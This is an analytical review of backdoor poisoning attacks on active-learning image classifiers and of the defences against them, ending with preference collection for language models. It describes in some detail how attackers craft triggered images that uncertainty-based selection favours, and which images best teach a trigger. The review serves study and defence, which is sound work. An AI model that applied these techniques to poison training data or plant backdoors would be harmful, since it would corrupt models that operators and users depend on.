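Designing planted items to suit a selection rule takes extra work and usually some access to the model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weaker the attack would be if the learner picked planted items no more often than others. Two studies from 2025 help answer this. Zhi and colleagues compared learners that select by uncertainty with learners that select at random. Mendez compared planting items in the pool, without trying to get them selected, to altering items the learner had already selected.

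### A deployed model adapting to new data

ALA, the attack by Zhi and colleagues, targets a model that is already in use and performs well on familiar data. When new data arrives that looks different, perhaps because of fog or a worse camera, the operator uses active learning to choose which new images to label and continues training the model on them. The researchers chose this setting because an outsider can rarely reach the original training data but may be able to supply some of the new data. They also argue that attacking a poorly trained model would achieve little, since its predictions are already unreliable.

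The attacker has white-box access to the model just before it selects, and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool. They can't see the original training data, change any label or influence the annotators.

The researchers imitated the change in the data by damaging each test image from CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) with a randomly chosen type of corruption. If the model still recognised the image, they tried other corruptions until it failed. The model therefore initially misclassified every genuine image in the pool, which is harsher than most real changes in data. The CIFAR-10 pool held 10,000 images, and the learner requested labels for 100 of them in each of ten rounds.

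### Searching for uncertain variants

The attacker ranks the new images by entropy, then works down the list, labelling images by hand until enough are from the target class. If ten classes are spread evenly through the ranking, the attacker has to label about 500 images, half as many as the learner will request, to find 50 of one class. Attackers who submit their own photographs already know what the photographs show, but they need a large collection to find many that the model is unsure about.

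Next, the attacker adds one of two triggers from earlier research. SIG is a wave pattern of light and dark stripes, like the one on the birds in the first section's example. CL combines a small patch with pixel changes calculated to mislead a classifier.

A trigger can make an image much less likely to be selected. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker added the CL trigger to some of the most uncertain images of the target class. Over ten rounds, a learner using entropy selected only 2.0% of these triggered images, while random selection picked 12.8%.

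ALA corrects for this with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies a candidate and keeps the best version. For each image, it produces 100 variants with small changes such as noise, blur or different brightness. It adds the trigger to every variant, because the learner will score the image with the trigger on it. It then runs the variants through the model, keeps the one with the highest entropy, removes the trigger and starts the next step from that variant.

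This search uses only the model's confidence scores, so an attacker with grey-box access could run it with the SIG trigger, even though the study assumes white-box access. Fifteen steps for 50 images would take 75,000 queries, and ranking the pool would take another 10,000, compared with up to 520,000 for one Double Cross trigger. But the attacker would have to make all these queries between the model's last update and its next selection.

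### What selection added

Zhi and colleagues planted images amounting to 0.5% of the pool, using each of the ten classes in turn as the target. These are the averages for CIFAR-10 with the SIG trigger after ten rounds:

| Selection rule | Selection rate without search | Selection rate after 15 steps | Attack success without search | Attack success after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
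| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |

With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would probably score about 10%, so the attack had little effect under random selection and much more under entropy selection. About half of that difference appeared without the search, when the attacker put the trigger on images the model already found uncertain, and the search accounted for the rest.

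After five steps of the search, the entropy learner selected 75.9% of the planted images and the attack success rate was 43.6%. Ten more steps raised the selection rate to 89.4% but left the success rate almost unchanged.

The researchers also forced the learner to take every planted image in the first round, and the attack then succeeded 46.0% of the time. They call this an estimated upper bound, but the least-confidence learner exceeded it. The entropy learner came within about two points of it, so on this data set the attacker would have gained very little from controlling the selection directly.

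Margin selection was harder to exploit because the search optimises for high entropy, which can spread confidence over many classes without making the top two close. On Fashion-MNIST, a margin learner selected only 11.8% of the optimised SIG images, against 9.4% under random selection. Zhi and colleagues did not test a search for small margins, so their results don't show that margin selection is safer against an attacker who expects it.

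### Nearly half of the first batch

The planted images made up a much larger share of the first batch than of the pool. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% of the pool is 50 images. In the first round, the entropy learner selected 89.4% of these, or about 45, and the whole round took 1% of the pool, or 100 images. The planted share of the first batch was therefore

0.005 × 0.894 / 0.01 = 0.447,

or about 45%. Under random selection, the same batch would contain fewer than one planted image on average.

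The planted images made up an even larger share of the batch's target-class images. If the other 55 images were spread evenly over the ten classes, only five or six would be genuine examples of the target class, so about nine in ten of the batch's images in that class would carry the trigger.

After this one round, the attack success rate was already 41.2%, and nine more rounds raised it by only 2.5 points. The search had tuned the images to the initial model, which retraining then changed. On average, about five of the 50 planted images missed the first batch, and the learner almost never picked them later. Zhi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can alter images only before they enter the pool should try to get as many as possible selected immediately.

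Doubling the number of planted images to 100, or 1% of the pool, raised the final success rate only from 43.7% to 48.1%. The gain was small even though the entropy learner selected about 73 of the planted images in the first round, which had 100 places.

An operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. When 0.5% of the images were planted, the entropy learner reached 55.2% accuracy on the clean new images, compared with 55.0% for a model trained without planted images. The planted images had correct labels, and more than 950 of the 1,000 labels went to genuine images.

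A learner that chose items at random did slightly better on the same task, with 57.8% accuracy, so choosing by entropy had exposed this model to the attack without improving its accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, however, accuracy was 52.5% with entropy and 50.1% with random selection, so choosing at random would have lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

### When the trigger matters more

The highest success rate for ALA, 94%, comes from SVHN with the SIG trigger and 1% of the pool planted. The full set of results at that planting rate, after 15 search steps, shows how much the value of selection varied:

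| Trigger and data | Selection rate, entropy | Attack success, entropy | Attack success, random | Attack success, all selected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 48.1% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| SIG, Fashion-MNIST | 79.7% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| SIG, SVHN | 86.2% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| CL, CIFAR-10 | 74.0% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 66.6% |
| CL, Fashion-MNIST | 61.8% | 22.4% | 13.3% | 47.6% |
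| CL, SVHN | 67.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

On SVHN, the SIG attack succeeded 84.4% of the time even when the learner selected at random, about ten points below the 94% figure. Even that difference is uncertain, because the random learner's success rate ranged from 74.5% to 84.4% depending on the number of search steps, which should hardly affect a learner that ignores uncertainty. The 94% figure therefore mostly reflects how easily the model learned this trigger from a few examples. The CIFAR-10 results are much better evidence that selection matters.

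The CL trigger failed on SVHN. The learner selected two thirds of the planted images, but the attack's success rate stayed at 10.1%. The rate was no higher when the learner selected all of them, because selection can't help an attacker if the model doesn't learn the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, CL succeeded more often than SIG when the learner took every planted image at once, by 66.6% to 60.3%. CL fell behind only when its images had to pass selection, even though the entropy learner selected nearly the same share of CL images as SIG images. Zhi and colleagues suggest that SIG did better because it is a stronger trigger that is easier to learn, but that does not explain why CL did better without selection. The search may have damaged CL's trigger, which relies on finely calculated pixel changes, because ALA made the images more uncertain partly by adding noise and blur. The study did not test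 this explanation.

Zhi and colleagues describe the triggers as imperceptible, but their experiments took every label from the data sets, so no person looked at the planted images. The SIG stripes had an amplitude of 50. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as they usually do, the stripes changed brightness by up to a fifth of the full range, which people might well notice on a clear photograph. The stripes would be harder to notice in this pool, where the genuine images were also damaged.

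### Images built on a substitute model

An attacker without access to the victim model might train a similar one and build planted images for that. Zhi and colleagues tried this with substitutes that had a different architecture or different random starting values. Learners using uncertainty rules then selected the planted images about as often as random selection would, and the attack success rate also fell to about the level seen with random selection. The researchers give no figures for these tests.

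They also tried three common ways of making attacks carry over from one model to another: building the images against several models at once, using gradients, and transforming the images during the search. None of these restored the advantage. They found that the images with the highest entropy, which a model is least sure about, differed from model to model, even when the models performed similarly.

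This seriously limits ALA as an outsider's attack. At the random rate, the learner would label only about five of the 50 planted CIFAR-10 images in ten rounds, and the attacker would gain nothing from the search.

The result doesn't rule out every attack without white-box access. Double Cross succeeded when the attacker saw only the victim's predicted labels. The feature collisions of Müller and Böttinger need no queries because the victim builds on the exact downloaded network that the attacker has. Without one of these connections to the victim's model, an attacker has no demonstrated way to make a learner favour planted items.

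Researchers have attacked selection rules since 2012, and Double Cross tuned its trigger for selection in 2021. Zhi and colleagues overlook this work when they call ALA the first framework to attack an active learner through its selection rule. Their paper cites neither Double Cross nor Müller and Böttinger. It does add a direct comparison of three uncertainty rules with random and forced selection, and the negative result on substitute models.

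### Poisoning before and after selection

Mendez instead studied the value of selection by guaranteeing it to one of two attackers. The attacker without the guarantee put triggers on random items in the pool, which the learner might or might not select. The other waited until the learner had selected a batch, then put triggers on some of the items in it. Neither attacker designed the items to look uncertain.

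The learner was a small image classifier that used least confidence to select 1,500 items in each of 15 rounds. The data sets were CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), and GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). Mendez used two triggers: LIRA, which adds faint noise, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image. The attackers in this experiment apparently also changed the labels of poisoned items to the target class, which ALA's attacker cannot do.

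With a poisoning rate of 1%, the final attack success rates were:

| Data | Trigger | Poisoned before selection | Poisoned after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% |

Poisoning after selection did better every time, by between 1 and 38 points. Mendez explains that the model trains on every item poisoned after selection, but may never select an item poisoned in the pool, or may select it only in a later round. Raising the rate to 5% nearly closed the gap for LIRA on GTSRB, but WaNet on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 98% of the time when items were poisoned after selection and 75% when they were poisoned before it.

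The two poisoning rates are not quite comparable, because one is a share of the pool and the other a share of each batch. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the pool is 474 items. The learner labelled 22,500 of the pool's 47,400 items, or about 47%. If it selected planted items at the same rate as the others, it would select about 225 of them, which is also the number poisoned by the attacker who altered 1% of each batch. The thesis doesn't report how many planted items the learner actually selected.

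The learner may have selected fewer than that. As with Double Cross, a model that has learned the trigger should become confident about the remaining triggered items and stop selecting them. An attacker who poisons each batch after selection doesn't have this problem. But the accuracy figures don't fit this explanation well, because fewer planted items should do less damage. At these two poisoning rates, poisoning GTSRB before selection reduced accuracy on clean images by 16 to 32 points, compared with 9 to 14 points for poisoning after selection. Mendez describes the accuracy losses as low, which is true of MNIST but not of GTSRB.

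Selection can also do little to help an attacker when the learner labels nearly half the pool. Even if the learner had selected every planted item, those items' share of the new labels would have been only about twice their share of the pool. In ALA's first round, it could have been up to a hundred times their share of the pool.

To poison data after selection, an attacker must reach it before training, for example by working for a company that handles the labelling. Outsiders rarely have that access, and Mendez acknowledges that needing it makes the stronger attack less realistic. An attacker who has it doesn't have to get past the selection rule, so the comparison mainly shows how much an attacker loses by having to work from outside.

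Even this insider depends on the learner's choices if the labels must stay correct. In a separate experiment, Mendez let the attacker put triggers only on images already in the target class. An average batch of 1,500 traffic signs contains about 35 from each of the 43 classes, so an attacker allowed to poison 5% of the batch, or 75 images, would usually run out of suitable ones. On GTSRB, the LIRA attack succeeded 0.04% of the time against ResNet, a deeper network than the small classifier. Against the small classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it succeeded 91% of the time.

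### Which images teach a trigger best

ALA's attacker deliberately uses images that the model finds uncertain, but another experiment by Mendez seems to advise the opposite. After the learner had selected each batch, the attacker poisoned either the images the model was most confident about or those it was least confident about. The triggers were small white squares and a checkerboard, and the attacker changed the labels. These results are for batches of 1,500 with 5% poisoned:

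| Data and model | Attack success, confident images | Attack success, uncertain images | Accuracy lost, confident images | Accuracy lost, uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 89.8% | 33.1% | 9.0 points | 0.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 80.5% | 7.2% | 32.0 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | 91.8% | 53.8% | 1.4 points | 2.9 points |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 94.6% | 45.5% | 66.3 points | 5.5 points |
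| GTSRB, Inception | 54.6% | 72.1% | 8.7 points | 9.5 points |

Models usually learned the backdoor better from images they classified confidently, although Inception, another deep network, showed the reverse on GTSRB. Mendez suggests that models learn and retain these images more reliably, and that uncertain images are noisier and carry the trigger less well.

Some of the high success rates may be misleading. The ResNet trained on traffic signs lost 66 points of accuracy, so it may have assigned the target class to many signs whether or not they carried a trigger. That would raise the measured success rate without a working backdoor. The best evidence for confident images comes from Inception on CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 38 points higher and accuracy barely changed.

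The apparent conflict with ALA probably comes from the labels. As in Double Cross, a correctly labelled image affects the model more when the model is unsure of it, because the effect is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in the given label.

If the attacker can change the labels and wants the trigger to make the model predict "bird", an obvious cat labeled "bird" is a good choice. The model may give "bird" a confidence of only 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99, and nothing in the picture except the trigger supports the new label. An uncertain image might already look somewhat like a bird to the model, so the model would depend less on the trigger to fit the label. Training the model to label obvious cats as birds could also explain the lost accuracy.

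Research on ordinary data poisoning, which has no selection step, supports the first half of this explanation. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put the SIG trigger on 10% of one CIFAR-10 class without changing any labels. They ranked the images by how hard they were for a model to learn, and the attack worked better when the poisoned images were harder. They reason that a model uses the trigger as a shortcut when the rest of the image is hard to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives a similar account. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) extends the idea to text. It notes that choosing which examples to poison can help attackers who keep the correct labels, while attackers who change labels have done well with random examples.

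When the labels are correct, images the learner is uncertain about are more likely to be selected and also teach the trigger better. An attacker who can change labels faces more of a conflict, because the images that best teach the trigger are those the learner is confident about, which an uncertainty rule tends to pass over. In the thesis, though, the learner was confident about these images only in comparison with the rest of a batch it had already chosen for uncertainty.

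Nguyen and colleagues also found hard images without access to the victim. They ran the target-class images through a public pretrained network and chose those whose features were furthest from their nearest neighbours. With the SIG trigger on 10% of the class, the attack success rate was 85.4%, compared with 60.5% for randomly chosen images. Nobody appears to have tested whether an active learner would select such images more often than others. ALA's failure with substitute models is a reason to doubt that it would. But ALA searches for small alterations that make an image hard for one model to classify, whereas an image that is unusual for its class may be hard for many models.

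## Selection rules built for a pool that may be poisoned

An operator can try to remove planted items before the learner selects from the pool, usually with an anomaly detector. The detector compares each item with the rest of the data and discards those that look out of place. Work on protecting active learners goes back at least to 2016, when Pi and colleagues presented a defence for document classification at a signal-processing conference.

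An active learner also looks for unusual items, and Mendez warns that filters that discard them can remove the items it most needs. Suppose a pool of 10,000 program files contains 50 planted files and 100 from a new family of malware. A filter that discards the 200 strangest files may remove all 150, and then the learner will never ask anyone to label the new malware.

The conflict is only partial, because an item can be unusual in two ways. It may be rare, meaning little else in the pool resembles it, or the model may be unsure how to classify it. A photograph of a common breed of dog can confuse a model because it looks like another common breed, and a filter that removes only rare items would keep it. Such a filter does little harm when the classes never change, as with handwritten digits, but a lot in security, where the rare file may be the new attack.

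The published attacks also differ in how rare their planted items are. The colliding images of Müller and Böttinger have features close to zero, which genuine images almost never have, so a filter should find them. The planted images in Double Cross and ALA are ordinary photographs with a pattern on top, and may not be rare.

A filter also needs a trustworthy sample of normal data. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis contrast two situations. In the easier one, the operator starts with clean data and can check whether later additions reduce accuracy on a clean validation set. In the harder one, the poison may have been there from the beginning, and no time stamps or records of origin identify a clean part. Even in the easier situation, the check finds only attacks that reduce accuracy, and ALA and Double Cross did not reduce it.

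One compromise is to set unusual items aside instead of deleting them. People would still label them, but the learner would train on them only after someone had checked where they came from. The operator would still learn about the new malware, but later, and a spammer may only want to cause a delay.

### Choosing items far from the labelled ones

Another approach is to change what the learner looks for. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, designed a learner that selects items unlike those it has already labelled. It first sorts the unlabelled items into clusters by their features. From each cluster it then takes the items that solve

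max over x₁ in A꜀ of [ min over x₂ in D of d(x₁, x₂) ],

where A꜀ is the set of unlabelled items in cluster c, D is the labelled set, and d is the distance between two items' features. The learner finds each unlabelled item's nearest labelled neighbour and picks the items whose nearest neighbour is furthest away.

Suppose each item has one feature. The labelled items lie at 0 and 10, and a cluster contains unlabelled items at 2, 5, 9 and 14. Their distances to the nearest labelled item are 2, 5, 1 and 4, so the learner picks the item at 5 and then the one at 14. The formula contains no measure of uncertainty, so the learner makes the same picks wherever the decision boundary lies, and an attacker gains nothing by making the model unsure.

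Uncertainty comes into the method through adversarial examples, which are items altered just enough for the classifier to get them wrong. The size of the smallest alteration that works shows how close the original is to the boundary. For a flat boundary w·x + b = 0, that size is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The 2017 attacker made planted items by moving genuine points exactly this distance. For the point at (3, −1) in that example, the distance was about 2.24 units. A neural network's boundary has no such simple formula, so Lin, Luley and Xiong used two standard search methods, C&W and DeepFool, to find small changes that fool the network.

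The learner can add the altered images to its training data without asking for new labels, since an airplane with a few changed pixels is still an airplane. The alterations also provide a possible stopping test, in which the learner stops asking for labels once every labelled item needs an alteration larger than some threshold.

Both uses could help an attacker. If a planted image carries a trigger, its altered copies will probably carry it too, so the model trains on the trigger more often. But training on altered images can also make a model less sensitive to faint patterns, as robust training did against Double Cross, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. The stopping test could fail against feature collisions, because the model's uncertainty about colliding items stays high however many of them people label. A learner that relied on this test alone would keep requesting labels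 until its budget ran out.

### Checking the people who label

The method also includes a defence against bad labels. The operator keeps a small, representative labelled set secret and tests the model on it after each round. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, three other people relabel the new batch. The learner discards any item on which they disagree. If they agree with one another but not with the original labeller, the operator trusts that labeller less from then on.

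The number three comes from a short calculation. If one person is right with probability P₁, the probability that at least one of h people is right is

1 − (1 − P₁)ʰ,

provided their mistakes are independent. Lin, Luley and Xiong wanted this to be at least 99.95%. They took P₁ to be 93.91%, an earlier estimate of how well people label CIFAR-10 images, and three people are then enough.

Requiring all three to agree is much stricter. They would all be right only 83% of the time, so the learner would discard about 17% of the genuine images in a suspect batch. Most of those would presumably be hard to recognise, so this check also tends to remove the kind of image an active learner is designed to select.

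### Airplanes and frogs

Lin, Luley and Xiong tested the whole method on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and frogs, with 3,000 training images. They compared it only with random selection. A classifier trained on all 3,000 images was 89% accurate, so they counted how many labels each learner needed to reach that level. The labellers made honest mistakes on 5% of the images. Without an attack, the results over 30 runs were:

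| Labels needed for 89% accuracy | Random selection | Lin, Luley and Xiong's method |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,186 | 572 |
| Standard deviation | 183 | 52 |
| Fewest | 608 | 462 |
| Most | 1,536 | 672 |

The new method needed about half as many labels and was more consistent. But it also trained on the extra altered images, so the selection formula may not account for all of the improvement.

In the mislabelling attack, one of eleven labellers deliberately marked airplanes as frogs. The new method still reached 89% accuracy with roughly 1,000 labels, about a third of the training images, though the attack raised the number of labels it needed by about three quarters. The random learner's accuracy stayed between 44% and 52%, even with all 3,000 images.

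The random learner's collapse is surprising. If the eleven labellers shared the images equally, about 14% of the airplanes would be labelled "frog" and about 5% of the frogs "airplane". With most of its labels right, a classifier should tell airplanes from frogs far better than a coin toss would. Lin, Luley and Xiong don't explain the result or say whether the labels they counted include those from the three people who rechecked suspect batches.

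The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the selection formula, because the new method had the secret test set, the relabelling and the scores for each labeller, and the random learner had none of them. These checks probably provided most of the protection against a corrupt labeller. They wouldn't catch an outsider who plants correctly labelled items, because accuracy wouldn't fall and the relabelling would never begin. Even if it did, the three labellers would confirm the labels.

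### The poison images were not built to be selected

The other attack in the study did use planted images. Lin, Luley and Xiong made them with the Poison Frogs method of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives an image of one class the features of a test image from the other. Adding a faint watermark of the test image to the planted images made the attack stronger. They kept only the 67 sets of images that fooled their baseline model.

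These images were designed to cause one particular mistake once the model had trained on them. Their design didn't make an uncertainty rule more likely to select them. It didn't make the new distance rule more likely to select them either, because their features matched those of ordinary test images. The study doesn't report how many of them the distance rule selected.

Under this attack, the two learners had similar test accuracy, and the new method again needed half as many labels. But Poison Frogs is meant to make the model misclassify only its target and leave overall accuracy unchanged, so similar accuracy is little evidence of whether the attack worked. Lin, Luley and Xiong left out uncertainty sampling because they expected it to do worse than random selection under attack, so the test doesn't compare their rule with the kind of rule most attackers exploit. The study doesn't show whether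 the method would stop items planted to be selected.

If an attacker planted an item at 30 in the one-feature example, the formula suggests that the learner would pick it first, because its nearest labelled neighbour is 20 units away. An item with unusual extracted features is easier to make than one that falls exactly on a boundary, and making it requires no knowledge of the classifier's latest state.

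The rule does limit repetition. Once someone has labelled an item at 30, any others at the same place have a distance of zero, so the rule no longer favours them. This should work against feature collisions, which depend on the learner choosing hundreds of nearly identical items. But the formula measures distances only to items that already have labels, so several copies could still get into the same batch. Updating the distances after every pick would prevent that.

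Clustering also limits the damage. If a learner takes ten items from each of ten clusters, planted items that all fall into one cluster can fill at most a tenth of the batch. In ALA's first round, planted items filled almost half. But if the planted items are different enough to form their own cluster, the learner will take ten of them. An attacker could get around both limits by spreading strange items over the whole feature space, although an anomaly detector would find these items more easily.

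### Combining selection rules

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis call an attack "reactive" if it exploits knowledge of a particular defence. They think an attacker may well know everything about a classifier but is less likely to know every detector running alongside it. Keeping a defence secret may therefore help for a while, but they consider secrecy unreliable. The defences below need to do some good even after an attacker learns of them.

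David Miller and colleagues proposed mixed selection, in which the learner picks its selection rule at random, making it harder for an attacker to get planted items selected. How much this helps depends on how different the rules are. Least confidence, margin and entropy rank items identically when there are two classes, so switching among them would not protect a spam filter that sorts messages into spam and not spam. Even with ten classes, images tuned for entropy also did well under least confidence. An attacker would find it harder to design items for a mixture of uncertainty, distance and random selection.

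It also matters when the learner switches rules. A learner that chooses at random among three rules each round, only one of which favours the planted items, has a 98% chance of using the vulnerable rule at least once in ten rounds. One round was enough for ALA, which got about 45 of its 50 images selected in the first round. But ALA had tuned those images to the model before that round, so they might have been much less likely to be selected if the learner had first retrained on a clean batch. Starting with a random batch could therefore help against that attack. Splitting every batch among the rules would give steadier protection, because no single rule could fill a whole batch.

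The learner could instead combine the rules into one score, for example by choosing only items that are both uncertain and similar to much of the pool, as in the older remedy that Settles described. This rules out the crudest outliers, but it also penalises new kinds of genuine item. An attacker with many items could make them similar to one another, so that each looks typical of the pool.

### Limits on contributors

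An operator can also cap the number of *selected* items that come from one contributor. The cap limits the attacker's share of the training data, which selection would otherwise multiply, but it doesn't make a planted item less attractive to the learner or less harmful.

A limit of two selected items per contributor in each batch would cut the 45 planted images in ALA's first batch to two. An attacker would need 23 accounts to get all 45 selected. Limiting selections also restricts honest contributors less than limiting submissions would, because they could still upload thousands of photographs. The limit is a bigger drawback where most data comes from a few sources, such as one hospital or a handful of cameras.

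A per-account limit that resets each round would not be enough, because an attacker could use one account over many rounds. Double Cross worked better with two rounds of 256 images than with one round of 512. An attacker could also open more accounts, and the limit fails completely if the operator can't tell who supplied each item, as with pictures collected from the open web.

Active learning may itself help to find groups of false accounts. Bressan (2026), in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, studies a network in which an adversary has hidden a set of corrupted members and can link them to one another and to genuine members. The algorithm queries the labels of particular members, corrupted or genuine, and uses them to recover approximately the whole corrupted set.

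The number of questions the search needs depends on how many genuine members have links to corrupted ones and on how well connected the genuine network is. If the members are accounts, a group of false accounts with few genuine contacts should take few questions to expose. An attacker could increase the number of questions needed by getting links to more genuine users. Bressan's result is mathematical, and applying it to a pool would require useful links between contributors, which a collection of anonymous uploads may not have.

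### Checks on whole batches

Selection concentrates planted items, which can make them easier to find. In ALA's experiment, planted images made up one in 200 of the pool but almost half of the first batch of 100. An operator who checked that batch for groups with similar features, or for a repeated pattern, would have had a much better chance of finding them than one who searched all 10,000 images in the pool.

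Mendez recommends concentrating checks on the first few rounds, when models in the thesis were most vulnerable. Two existing tools, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, search a model's internal features for signs of poisoned training items. Such a check could block the selection of poisoned items if it runs before they go to annotators, or the harm they cause if it runs just before training.

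About nine in ten of the target-class images in ALA's first batch carried the trigger, so software that split the class into two groups and treated the smaller one as suspicious would remove the genuine images. Counting labels might work better. If the genuine images were spread evenly over ten classes, about half the batch would have the target label, compared with a tenth in a balanced batch. Uncertainty sampling can produce uneven batches without an attack, so the operator would need to know what is normal for that learner.

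An attacker who expected a batch check could plant fewer items per round or make them less alike, but a model learns a trigger most easily when it is the same on every image. Mendez reduced this problem by splitting a trigger into parts and planting different parts in different rounds. At test time, the complete trigger worked about as well as one planted whole from the start. Mendez suggests that this method might also get past the adversarial retraining of Lin, Luley and Xiong, but did not test this. The thesis does not consider attackers who adapt to defences.

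A batch check can also wrongly flag a new kind of item as an attack. A new malware family would be a group of similar files that the model classifies with low confidence, much like a set of planted files. Sending such a group to an expert makes more sense than deleting it, and the expert would have only a few files to examine.

### Letting annotators reject items

Letting annotators answer "neither" or "unsure" prevents the harm caused by forcing them to guess a label for an ambiguous planted item. This option would have removed many of the blended fives and sixes in the 2017 experiment.

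A rejected item can still use up part of the labelling budget. In the 2017 two-cloud attack, the learner eventually recovered because each planted point received a correct label, which helped to fix the boundary. If annotators had rejected all those points, the boundary would not have moved, and an attacker who kept planting new ones could have used up every request while the learner learned nothing. The operator would need to replace rejected items without counting them against the budget, or stop selecting from contributors whose items people often reject, although annotators would still lose time on the items they rejected.

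Letting annotators reject items leaves clean-label attacks largely unaffected. The workers who labelled Double Cross images on Amazon's service could choose "unsure", but did so for only four of 210 triggered images. Annotators might reject more if they were trained to spot triggers. Mendez considers such training promising but limited, because many modern triggers are too faint to see.

### Guarantees against any planted items

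A mathematical guarantee can cover attackers who know the defence, and nobody has to predict what they will do. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives such a guarantee for active learning from a pool that an adversary may have corrupted. The learner answers each question with a predicted label y and the amount of corruption η′ that the answer can withstand. If the attacker has corrupted a fraction η of the data and η′ is at least η, then y must be correct.

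For example, 50 corrupted items in a data set of 10,000 make η 0.5%. If the learner then answers "spam" with an η′ of 1%, the message is guaranteed to be spam, but an η′ of 0.2% gives no guarantee. The paper proves that a suitable active learner exists for any family of classifiers and any η, as long as some classifier in the family labels all the uncorrupted data correctly.

The guarantee holds for every way of corrupting that much of the data, so it covers items designed by someone who knows the selection rule. It also applies to every input, including one with a trigger. But a learner that always reported a very small η′ would satisfy the definition without being useful. The operator must also estimate how much of the pool an attacker could have corrupted, which is hard when anyone can contribute.

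## Preference collection for language models: what an outsider could plant

The attacks so far target classifiers, for which an item usually has one correct label. Developers of language models also train on preference comparisons, in which an annotator marks the better of two responses to a prompt and the right answer is often less clear. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so researchers have started using active learning to choose which ones to label. Several studies show that planted comparisons can corrupt a model, but none of them tested whether an active learner would select the planted comparisons.

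### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives every response a score r for how much people would like it. The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

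P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

Training changes the scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. As with classifiers, a label to which the model assigned a lower probability has a larger effect. In this example, choosing B would change the scores almost three times as much as choosing A.

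In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It uses the same formula, but in place of r it puts

β log( π(response) / π₀(response) ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. The formula then gives A only a 53% chance of winning, so further labels in favour of A will keep pushing the model the same way.

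The standard uncertainty formulas would all select the pair with the closest scores, but an active learner for preferences doesn't have to use any of them.

### How an active learner picks responses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. It takes its prompts from public collections, mainly UltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 language models that anyone can download each write a response. A reward model made of several small networks on top of a frozen language model then scores the responses. The networks' average score is the prediction, and their disagreement measures its uncertainty.

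The system selects two of the 30 responses and sends them to the annotator, which in these experiments was another large language model. The annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions, and the response with the higher average counts as the preferred one. After each batch of labels, the system retrains the reward model and moves on to the next prompts.

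One of its two new selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest *plausible* gap. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to one response's score and subtracts one from the other's:

choose A and B to maximise (r_A + u_A) − (r_B − u_B),

where u is the allowance. Suppose a prompt has three responses:

| Response | Predicted score | Allowance | Lowest plausible score | Highest plausible score |
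|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

DeltaUCB picks A and C, because A's score could be as high as 2.5 and C's as low as −0.5. A rule that selects near-ties would pick B and C, whose predicted scores are only 0.5 apart. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws two random sets of scores from the range that is plausible under the reward model. It takes the best response from one set and the worst from the other.

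Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear difference in quality gives a cleaner lesson than a choice between two strong answers. Their results support this. They compared the new rules with random selection and with InfoMax, an older rule that picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The table shows how far each rule raised the average score of a DPO-trained language model on four tests, and the score of a separately trained reward model on one test:

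| Selection rule | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| InfoMax | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| DRTS | 12.7 points | 31.2 points |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |

With the new rules, language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons did better than models trained on 60,000 randomly selected ones. Melikidze and colleagues report that the rules cut the number of annotations needed by up to five sixths overall. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on a full data set collected without active selection. The rules reduce only annotation, since the system still has to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

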